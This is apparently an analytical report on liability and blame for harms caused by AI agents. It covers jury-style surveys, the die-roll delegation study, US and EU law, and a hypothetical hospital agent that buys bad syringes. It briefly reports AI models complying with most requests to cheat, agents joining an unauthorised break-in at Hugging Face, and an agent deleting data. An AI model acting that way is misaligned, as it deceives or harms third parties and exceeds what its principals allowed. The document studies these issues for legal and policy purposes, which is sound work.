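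If the company should be responsible for its AI, as an employer is for an employee, both the proportional answer and the last one misplace fault. By that standard, 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%) moved fault to the user or victim. If jurors may raise everyone's share in proportion, the figure falls to 26 of 95 (27%). These counts are small, but even the lower figure matters to victims, because their compensation usually shrinks as their share of the fault grows.

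The patients injured by the syringes only accepted an injection, so the agent's share would more likely move to the buyer. That share may not reach the company that deployed the agent. One juror assigned 65% of the fault for the deleted data to the AI and none to the company, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". A company that advertises its agent as autonomous could therefore attract less blame without the "responsibility laundering" that critics of legal personhood for AI fear.

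Jurors who gave the AI more fault were at most slightly more likely to think the AI systems they used could plan or feel. Nyilasy and colleagues also found that beliefs about the AI's mind did not explain their result. What people hear about the AI's role and freedom may therefore matter more than whether they think of it as a person.

### Vague instructions and dishonesty

Judgments of blame are only indirect evidence about care. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) measured conduct directly. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a simple program do it. In the first study, 597 people had no choice about whether to delegate. In the second, with 801 people, about half of those who could delegate did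 so. The shares of honest participants were almost the same in both studies.

| How people reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| By themselves | about 95% |
| By writing a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

The dial had seven settings, and Köbis and colleagues counted only the one for greatest accuracy as honest, which makes the last figure look worse. But the main findings also held when they measured how much the reports were inflated.

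People cheated more when they could be less precise about what they wanted, for example by asking the program for profit without telling it to lie. This resembles the worry that sharing responsibility weakens it, but the number of parties did not change, since everyone who delegated had a single program. A person who shares responsibility with ten firms can still know what she has asked for if she writes an exact rule.

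Most current agents take written instructions instead of settings on a dial. In another study, 390 people wrote instructions for human and machine agents, and by their own account about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. They did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked humans. In a similar experiment on tax, participants asked machines to cheat slightly more than they asked humans.

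The larger difference was in how often the agents complied with the requests. About half of the human agents refused requests to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests and Llama 3.3 with 79%. These models are old, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident did refuse to join the attack, so the figures are a poor guide to what agents do now. But the experiment does identify one thing a delegation chain loses when AI agents replace people, namely employees who might each refuse an improper order.

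### More responsible parties and more care

Floridi predicts that people who know they will all be held responsible for a harm will monitor their own conduct and one another's, which is the opposite of what the critics fear. None of these experiments tests that prediction, because the people who delegated die rolls did not share responsibility with anyone and faced no penalty, and the other studies measured opinions after the event.

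The ratings in the hacking studies bear on whether people could accept such a rule. Participants rated each party separately and could have given everyone 100. Without the developer, the causal ratings of the user and the AI added up to about 130. With the developer, the three ratings added up to about 193. Adding a party can therefore increase the total, so people do not treat responsibility as a fixed amount to divide. But the user's rating fell when the developer was included, so people do not judge each party entirely on its own conduct, which Floridi's default would require.

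The pilots of Flight 447 are a harder case for Floridi. One of them was legally responsible for the aircraft and all of their lives were at stake, but this did not help them understand what the plane was doing. Elish cites research in which pilots generally paid less attention as automation increased, and their skills faded with lack of practice. The two less experienced pilots had mostly flown planes that they monitored more than they controlled. A pharmacist who approves hundreds of good orders in a row may similarly lose the habit of checking, however much responsibility she has.

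Sharing oversight does not solve the problem if the overseers can't see each other's work. The two pilots at the controls cancelled out each other's movements. Anthropic and its evaluator Irregular could each have discovered that their test machines were online, but neither did. These single cases do not establish that one overseer would have done better, but they suggest that Floridi's mechanism works only when, as with the three Dutch cyclists, everyone can see what is wrong and easily correct it.

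### What people assign and what they should

Carro and Lagnado write that their results run counter to the idea of a responsibility gap, because people still hold humans responsible when an AI has acted on its own. But a survey cannot establish whether anyone meets the conditions for blame. For example, the user who only mentioned his campaign had neither control nor foresight, regardless of how participants judged him.

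Some of the patterns are reasonable, such as blaming a user less for a crime he did not ask for, or blaming a developer that skipped its tests. Others have no good justification. A buyer's responsibility should not depend on whether a witness describes her agent as one system or two, and a user who leaves an agent unsupervised should not owe less care because the developer was careless too. Investigators could avoid these mistakes by deciding what each party should have done before comparing the parties.

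What people actually assign still matters to anyone who designs a scheme, because newspapers, employers and juries will apply their own intuitions to it. The evidence supports several choices for the hospital:

- **Instructions:** The software should make the buyer state her conditions, such as "licensed sellers only", and should not offer a slider between caution and low cost. Köbis and colleagues advise against any interface that helps people claim ignorance of how the machine will carry out their wishes. They also want people to keep the option of doing the task themselves, which 74% of participants in two of their studies preferred.
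- **Prohibitions:** A ban should name the forbidden act. In the die-roll experiment, general reminders about honesty did little to restrain the newer models, while an explicit ban on misreporting, placed after the user's instructions, worked best. A block in the payment tool would be safer still.
- **Oversight:** The pharmacist should count as a safeguard only if she can see the entry in the licence register and has the time and authority to stop the payment. Tests of the system should include her. Elish criticises autopilot certification for testing the software alone when accidents arise from how people and software work together.
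- **The agent's share:** The hospital should agree in advance to answer for whatever fault people attribute to its agent, so that this fault does not drift towards the buyer.

An agreement between the hospital and its suppliers does not bind the jurors who hear the patients' claim. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose changing the law so that anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care could owe the victim full compensation, even if jurors placed most of the fault on someone else.

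## How the law assigns liability for what AI agents do

Some jurors are willing to blame an AI agent, but nobody can sue one, because it has no legal existence and usually owns nothing. Courts and lawmakers have mostly adopted the tool view, and none of the main rules in force makes the agent itself liable, so a claim has to name a person or an organisation. A few official frameworks resemble the middle position, since they give each party duties before anything goes wrong.

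At least one company has used the agent view as a defence, in a case described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket for his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02.

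That case was easy because only one company could be held liable for the chatbot. When a hospital, an agent provider and two search firms are all involved in an order, ruling that the software itself cannot be liable does not help a court decide which of them is.

### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

Agency law covers cases in which one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential American summary of this law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it rather than as an agent. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) points out that companies therefore lose a defense when they use software. An employer can sometimes escape liability because an employee went off on a "frolic" of his own, but a company cannot make this argument about its software.

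The same rule also makes it harder for the patients to claim. An employer is normally liable for an employee's negligence at work, even if the employer was careful. If a purchasing clerk had negligently skipped the licence check, the patients could have claimed from the hospital for the clerk's negligence alone. With an AI agent there is no negligent employee at that step, so the patients have to show that a human was careless or a product was defective. A court could restore the easier claim by judging the agent's conduct as it would judge a clerk's, an idea List credits to his referee, but that is not yet the general rule.

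Agency law is more useful for deciding whether the hospital has to pay the seller. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, explains the main doctrines. The hospital gives express authority when the buyer tells the agent to spend up to $20,000, and it may give implied authority by letting similar orders through for months. The agent has apparent authority if the hospital's conduct leads the seller to reasonably believe that the agent is authorised to order. If the hospital learns that an order was unauthorised and keeps the goods anyway, it may have ratified the order. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, software can form a binding contract even if no human has reviewed it. Neither the act nor these doctrines decide who compensates an injured patient.

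*Agents Aren't Agents* gives a further reason why the legal category of agent fits AI agents badly. A legal agent owes its principal undivided loyalty, but the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who wrote its standing instructions and the user all steer an AI agent. When their instructions conflict, the developer's usually override the user's. The paper considers a hypothetical literary agency, LitAI, whose software pitches authors' novels to publishers. The software cannot be LitAI's subagent, because a subagent must be personally liable to the author and put the author's interests before LitAI's. The paper concludes that LitAI must be the agent and take full responsibility for what its software does.

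That conclusion fits a firm that offers to represent its customers, but it fits the hospital less well because the hospital's purchasing software orders in the hospital's own name. The hospital's use of its agent is closer to a person's use of a coding tool to update her own blog, a case in which the paper finds no agency relationship.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, which sells employers software for screening applicants. A federal court in California let his discrimination claims proceed on the theory that the company, rather than its software, could be liable as the employers' agent. According to Mondaq, this suggests that a vendor, and not only the customer who deploys its software, can be directly liable. The court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. The case concerned employment discrimination, so it is only an indirect precedent for a provider whose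 AI agent buys bad syringes.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The clearest judicial statement of the tool view came in August 2026, and it benefited the company that made the tool. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its users. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant entered customers' password-protected Amazon accounts at their request. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. It complained that the assistant violated its terms and did not identify itself as an AI agent. In March, a district court granted a temporary order against Perplexity, reasoning that the company needed Amazon's authorisation even if the customers had given theirs.

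On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, cancelled the order. The court described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It held that the users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. It was also concerned that Amazon's interpretation might expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

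Timaite and Castelle worry that calling software an agent lets a company shift blame onto it. In this case, calling the software a tool meant that the company's customers, rather than the company, performed the legally important act. In comments published with McCarthy's account, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks what this means for those customers. The court noted that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service, so a shopper who sends an agent to Amazon might be breaking a contract.

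The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under tort law, the law of civil wrongs that includes negligence. Goldman also thinks the result could change if a provider does more to help its users' agents, though the court did not say how much more.

The case is still going. In September, the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then amended its complaint to allege that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company had told the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). On 1 December, a district judge dismissed some of Amazon's claims but let those about iPhones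 and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

### Break-ins that nobody intended

Hacking laws are also hard to apply to AI agents because, as Dickinson Wright notes, they generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. The break-in at Hugging Face is an example.

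Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI over its agents' conduct, partly under the California computer law that Amazon used. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning may help OpenAI less than it helped Perplexity, which could point to shoppers who had told the assistant what to do. OpenAI was running its own agents in its own tests, so if those agents were tools, OpenAI was the one using them. The nonprofit would still have to address what OpenAI knew. Florida's attorney general has avoided much of that difficulty by suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer protection law.

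A bill in Congress would lower the mental standard for hacking by agents. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* sets out two main rules:

- An operator would be liable under the CFAA if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking.
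- A developer would be liable, in civil and criminal law, if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

Despite the headline, the bill would not make agents liable. The developer's rule is close to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's idea of a control gap, because liability depends on whether people closed off a danger they should have known about. The operator's rule is odder because MeriTalk's summary attaches recklessness to the agent, and it is unclear how a court would decide that software had been reckless. Anthropic analyzed its own models at length before concluding that they had been reckless.

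Congress had not passed the bill when Dickinson Wright wrote about it on 9 November. Its chances in the current Congress are poor. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports little action on AI safeguards over the past two years, and Democrats are planning their own proposals for January, when they take control of the Senate. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

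### Carelessness, defects and the defence that California banned

The syringe order involves no hacking, so the patients would rely mainly on negligence and product liability. Negligence claims are flexible, but what counts as reasonable care changes with practice. A hospital's decision to let an agent pay unknown sellers might have looked normal in 2025 but careless a few years later. Mondaq lists questions a court might ask, such as how carefully a company chose its vendor, tested the agent, monitored it and kept people involved.

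A product liability claim concerns the agent's design or its warnings. The patients could argue that the agent was defective because it paid for medical equipment without human approval, and that the provider could have built a safer version at reasonable cost. They could also argue that the provider should have warned the hospital that the agent sometimes skipped licence checks. Both arguments assume that the agent is a product, but American courts developed product liability law for physical goods. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Hawley and Durbin introduced in 2025, would settle the question nationally by classifying AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published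 by Hawley's office.

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

This puts the tool view into statute, but it changes less than it seems to. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this defence, and it stressed that plaintiffs must still prove every part of their case. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the ban might exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, but the final text expressly lets defendants present such evidence.

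The agent provider can therefore still argue that the harm was unforeseeable because no careful provider would have expected an agent to choose such a seller. To prove this, it may use much the same evidence as it would have used to argue that the agent chose the seller by itself, which it cannot tell a jury. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) warned that courts may struggle to apply ideas such as foreseeability and blame to systems that behave unpredictably. AB 316 does not make that task easier. The patients can still lose if everyone was careful, just as holders of the tool view accept that some harms are accidents.

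The statute may help with one problem that Nguyen and colleagues found, jurors who assign part of the fault to the AI. It preserves evidence about the fault of any other "person or entity", and an AI agent is presumably neither. But it doesn't specify which party should take the share that jurors would have given to the AI.

### Agents chosen while running

Most of these rules assume that someone can name the parties behind an agent. In a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan examines three doctrines and argues that these rules fail when one agent picks other agents from different companies while working.

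Under the component-parts doctrine, a firm that makes a sound part is usually not liable for a defect in the finished product, unless it was substantially involved in fitting the part into that product. The assembler is liable for the whole product, which works for a car because the carmaker chose the brakes before selling it. If the purchasing agent finds two search agents by itself, a court would have to decide whether the purchasing agent's provider "assembled" a product out of them, even though nobody at the provider had heard of either.

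The provider of a purchasing agent has arguably assembled the whole system, as a carmaker assembles a car, because it built software that connects to strangers and could have restricted the agent to an approved list. But a web browser also connects to strangers, and nobody thinks its maker has assembled every website. A purchasing agent lies somewhere between a finished car and a browser, and courts have yet to decide where.

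Employer liability also fits poorly, mainly because software is not an employee and the search firms are separate businesses. Even with humans, a company is generally not liable for an independent contractor's negligence. Srinivasan objects instead that employer liability requires a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions, and that this authorisation breaks down when agents hand work across companies. That slightly misstates the doctrine, since an employer can be liable for careless acts it never authorised, and even for some it prohibited, as long as the employee was doing the job.

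The patients could also sue several firms as joint wrongdoers. Srinivasan thinks that without a record of what passed between the agents, they would find it nearly impossible to prove which agent caused the harm. California law can require less proof than this suggests. Where two independent causes were each enough to produce a harm, its courts ask whether each was a substantial factor, so neither search firm could avoid liability by blaming the other's listing. And in *Summers v. Tice* (1948), where two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him, the California Supreme Court made each hunter prove that the shot was not his. But the injured man knew who the two hunters were, while patients who don't know which firms' agents took part would have nobody to name in the claim.

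Srinivasan therefore wants regulators to require a record of every handover between agents and an identity for each agent that is traceable to its developer. Lawmakers would then choose a rule for dividing liability, and they could presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it can prove otherwise. This applies Floridi's default to one party instead of all of them. It would give the patients a definite firm to sue, and that firm would have a strong reason to be careful about which agents its own agent could contact. But it would be hard on a small provider whose agent had relied on a large search firm's false statement.

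### The European Union and Singapore

The EU has gone further than California in specifying duties in advance, but its main AI law, the AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not provide for compensation. The Act distinguishes between a provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed and sells it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses the system in its work. For high-risk systems, the provider must manage risks, build in record-keeping and make human oversight possible. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs.

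These duties were due to apply from August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them until December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products. Hospital purchasing is not on the list, so the duties would probably not cover the syringe agent even then. The division into two roles also has a weakness. Srinivasan notes that when an agent calls another company's tool while running, no single party can see the whole chain, and the deployer may not know which other agents worked for it.

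In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI liability directive to make negligence claims easier. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims therefore still depend on each country's law.

The revised Product Liability Directive (2024) matters more to the patients. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to cover older ones. Four of its rules could help them:

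- Software is expressly a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. American courts are still working this out.
- A manufacturer is liable for a defect without proof of fault, as in California. It can also be liable for a component that it allowed others to connect, which can include a digital service the product needs in order to work.
- Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.
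- Companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and none can reduce what it owes the victim because someone else also contributed.

The rule on connected components could determine who assembled an agent's chain. A provider that lets its agent contact any search agent it finds has arguably consented to the connection. The provider could reply that its general consent to connections does not cover this particular one. No court has had a chance to choose between these readings.

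Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, is the nearest official equivalent to the middle position. Srinivasan describes it as the first government framework aimed specifically at agents. It advises organisations to set limits on what an agent can do before deploying it, make particular people accountable, use technical controls, and help users act responsibly. It also recommends that people approve an agent's most serious or irreversible actions. A hospital that followed this advice would probably never have let the agent pay an unknown seller by itself. But the framework is voluntary and does not settle who pays if the advice fails.

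### Contracts that move the loss

These rules keep responsibility with companies, but contracts can determine which company pays. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest builders of AI agents has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Vendors can also disclaim liability, cap damages or, as Mondaq notes, require the customer to keep a human in the loop. If the hospital's pharmacist approves orders without reading them, the vendor can also argue that the hospital broke the contract.

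Such terms have little in common with the contracts that Tomašev and colleagues propose, where each firm is responsible for the agents it brings in. These terms put the loss on the party that knows least about how the model works and has the least power to change it. A large hospital group might negotiate better terms, including a promise that the vendor will cover the group's losses, but a small clinic will probably have to accept what it is offered.

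The terms do not bind the patients, who can still sue the vendor. According to Mondaq, courts may look closely at a disclaimer by a party that in practice designed or controlled the agent. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

### The syringes in California and in Europe

Suppose the seller has disappeared and nobody can find the syringes' manufacturer. The hospital never reviewed the order, and the provider left out a licence check. Both search firms sold raw listings without promising to vet anyone.

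| Party | California | European Union, if the agent reached the market after 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Probably liable in negligence | Depends on national law; liable without fault in some countries |
| Agent provider | Probably liable in negligence if it sold the agent to hospitals; perhaps also for a defective product | Probably liable without fault, if a court accepts that the missing check was a defect and caused the injuries |
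| Search firms | Probably not liable | Uncertain; a listing may be only information |
| Model developer | Probably not liable | Probably not liable unless the model itself was defective |

In California, the patients' strongest claim is against the hospital. It let software choose medical equipment with no review, and AB 316 stops it from blaming the software. It would also be liable for any carelessness by its employee, the buyer. A strict liability claim over the syringes is less promising. In *Silverhart v. Mount Zion Hospital* (1971), a surgical needle broke inside a patient, and a California court held that the hospital was not strictly liable, because hospitals provide treatment and are not in the business of selling needles.

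The claim against the provider depends on whom it expected to use the agent. A provider that advertised to hospitals should have foreseen purchases of medical equipment. The search firms are harder to hold liable. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California court held Amazon strictly liable for a faulty battery from another seller, but Amazon had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped it, which is much more than a firm does when it only returns a listing.

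The patients may not recover everything even if they win. California makes each defendant liable for the whole economic loss, such as medical bills and lost wages, but only for its own share of compensation for pain and suffering. Suppose a jury awards a patient $1 million for economic loss and $1 million for pain and suffering, and assigns 40% of the fault to the hospital, 30% to the provider and 30% to the vanished seller. The patient can collect the full $1 million for economic loss from either the hospital or the provider. For pain and suffering, the hospital owes $400,000 and the provider owes $300,000. The patient cannot collect the seller's $300,000 unless somebody finds the seller. The patient would lose more if more members of the chain were untraceable.

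In the EU, the provider is more exposed. Its software clearly counts as a product, so the patients would not have to prove that the provider was careless. If they won, it would owe them their whole loss, however large the seller's part. But they would still have to persuade a court that software that makes purchases is unsafe if it does not check licences, and that the software caused injuries a syringe inflicted weeks later. The provider would probably argue that the defect was in the syringes and that its product worked. A search firm could argue that its listing is information, which the directive does not count as a product.

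The hospital's liability varies between countries. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country may make hospitals liable without fault for defective equipment they use in treatment, as France does. The case concerned a boy burned by a faulty heated mattress during an operation in Besançon. In a country without such a rule, the patients would have to prove that the hospital was negligent.

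One or two court decisions could change much of this. No court in California or Europe has ruled on a harmful purchase by an AI agent that chose its partners while running, and the outcome of such a case could depend on how good the records are. If a search agent has been abandoned and nobody can identify its owner, the injured party can't collect from that owner under either California's shares or Europe's full liability.

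### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a proposal that addresses missing owners, the "canine agentic framework" of Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. They would sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone controls them, as medieval English law did with animals.

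| | Someone is accountable | Nobody is accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Ordinary dogs, such as a city's advice chatbot: the owner corrects mistakes and compensates people | Foxes, such as an open model that thousands of people have copied and changed: society largely tolerates them |
| Higher risk | Dangerous dogs, such as a system that ranks emergency patients: closer regulation, with the owner liable | Wolves, such as agents that earn money and create further agents without oversight: regulators keep them away from anything dangerous |

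Weinstock suggests that AI agents carry digital "dog tags" that identify the owner and state what the agent is allowed to do. If an agent cannot be traced to anyone, he would hold the agent itself liable, as the law does a corporation, which brings back the problems of legal personhood.

Köhler used dogs to argue that an animal's independence does not make it hard to tell who is responsible for it. The Berkman Klein proposal accepts this for dogs and adds categories for cases where the argument fails. It also separates how dangerous an agent is from how far it has escaped anyone's responsibility, which people often confuse. Harvard Magazine confuses them by presenting the Hugging Face break-in as a version of the wolf scenario. OpenAI owned those agents and accepted responsibility, so they were closer to dangerous dogs that had got loose.

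Unlike an animal's species, an agent's category can also change while the agent is running. An abandoned search agent that lists office chairs is like a fox. If a hospital's purchasing agent finds it and asks for syringes, it becomes something like a wolf, although nothing about the search agent has changed. A regulator who classified it when it was set up would have got it wrong. It would be more practical to require agents that handle medical purchases to refuse to deal with any agent that has no tag, although someone could still put a false name on the tag.

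### Compulsory insurance

If nobody can find the owner, money for the victims has to come from somewhere else. Weinstock suggests industry-funded insurance pools or government compensation funds. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that experts at a Congressional Internet Caucus event in October discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 American law on nuclear accidents. Under that law, reactor operators must carry private insurance. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all operators contribute to a common fund, and the law caps their total liability in return.

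The panel had catastrophic risks in mind, and the model suits them better than it suits an error such as a bad order of syringes. Reactors are few, licensed and impossible to hide, so a regulator knows who has to contribute. But anyone can set up an agent on a rented server. The cap also leaves victims or the public to bear any loss above it.

Motor insurance is a closer match for everyday harms. Drivers must insure against injuring others, and EU countries must have a body that compensates victims of uninsured or unidentified vehicles. A similar fund for AI agents could pay the patients without anyone finding the owner of the abandoned search agent, and the hospital's insurer could deal with the rest. Like a fund in the agent's name, it would work only if somebody could enforce the duty to pay in.

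The contributors would then argue about who should pay the most. Model developers are the easiest to find and the most able to pay, but they often know the least about what a particular agent is doing. Deployers know more and could lower the risk by limiting their agents, but collecting from them is harder because there are far more of them. Premiums that rise with an agent's spending power and fall when it can deal only with approved partners would at least give hospitals a reason to set those limits before anyone is hurt.
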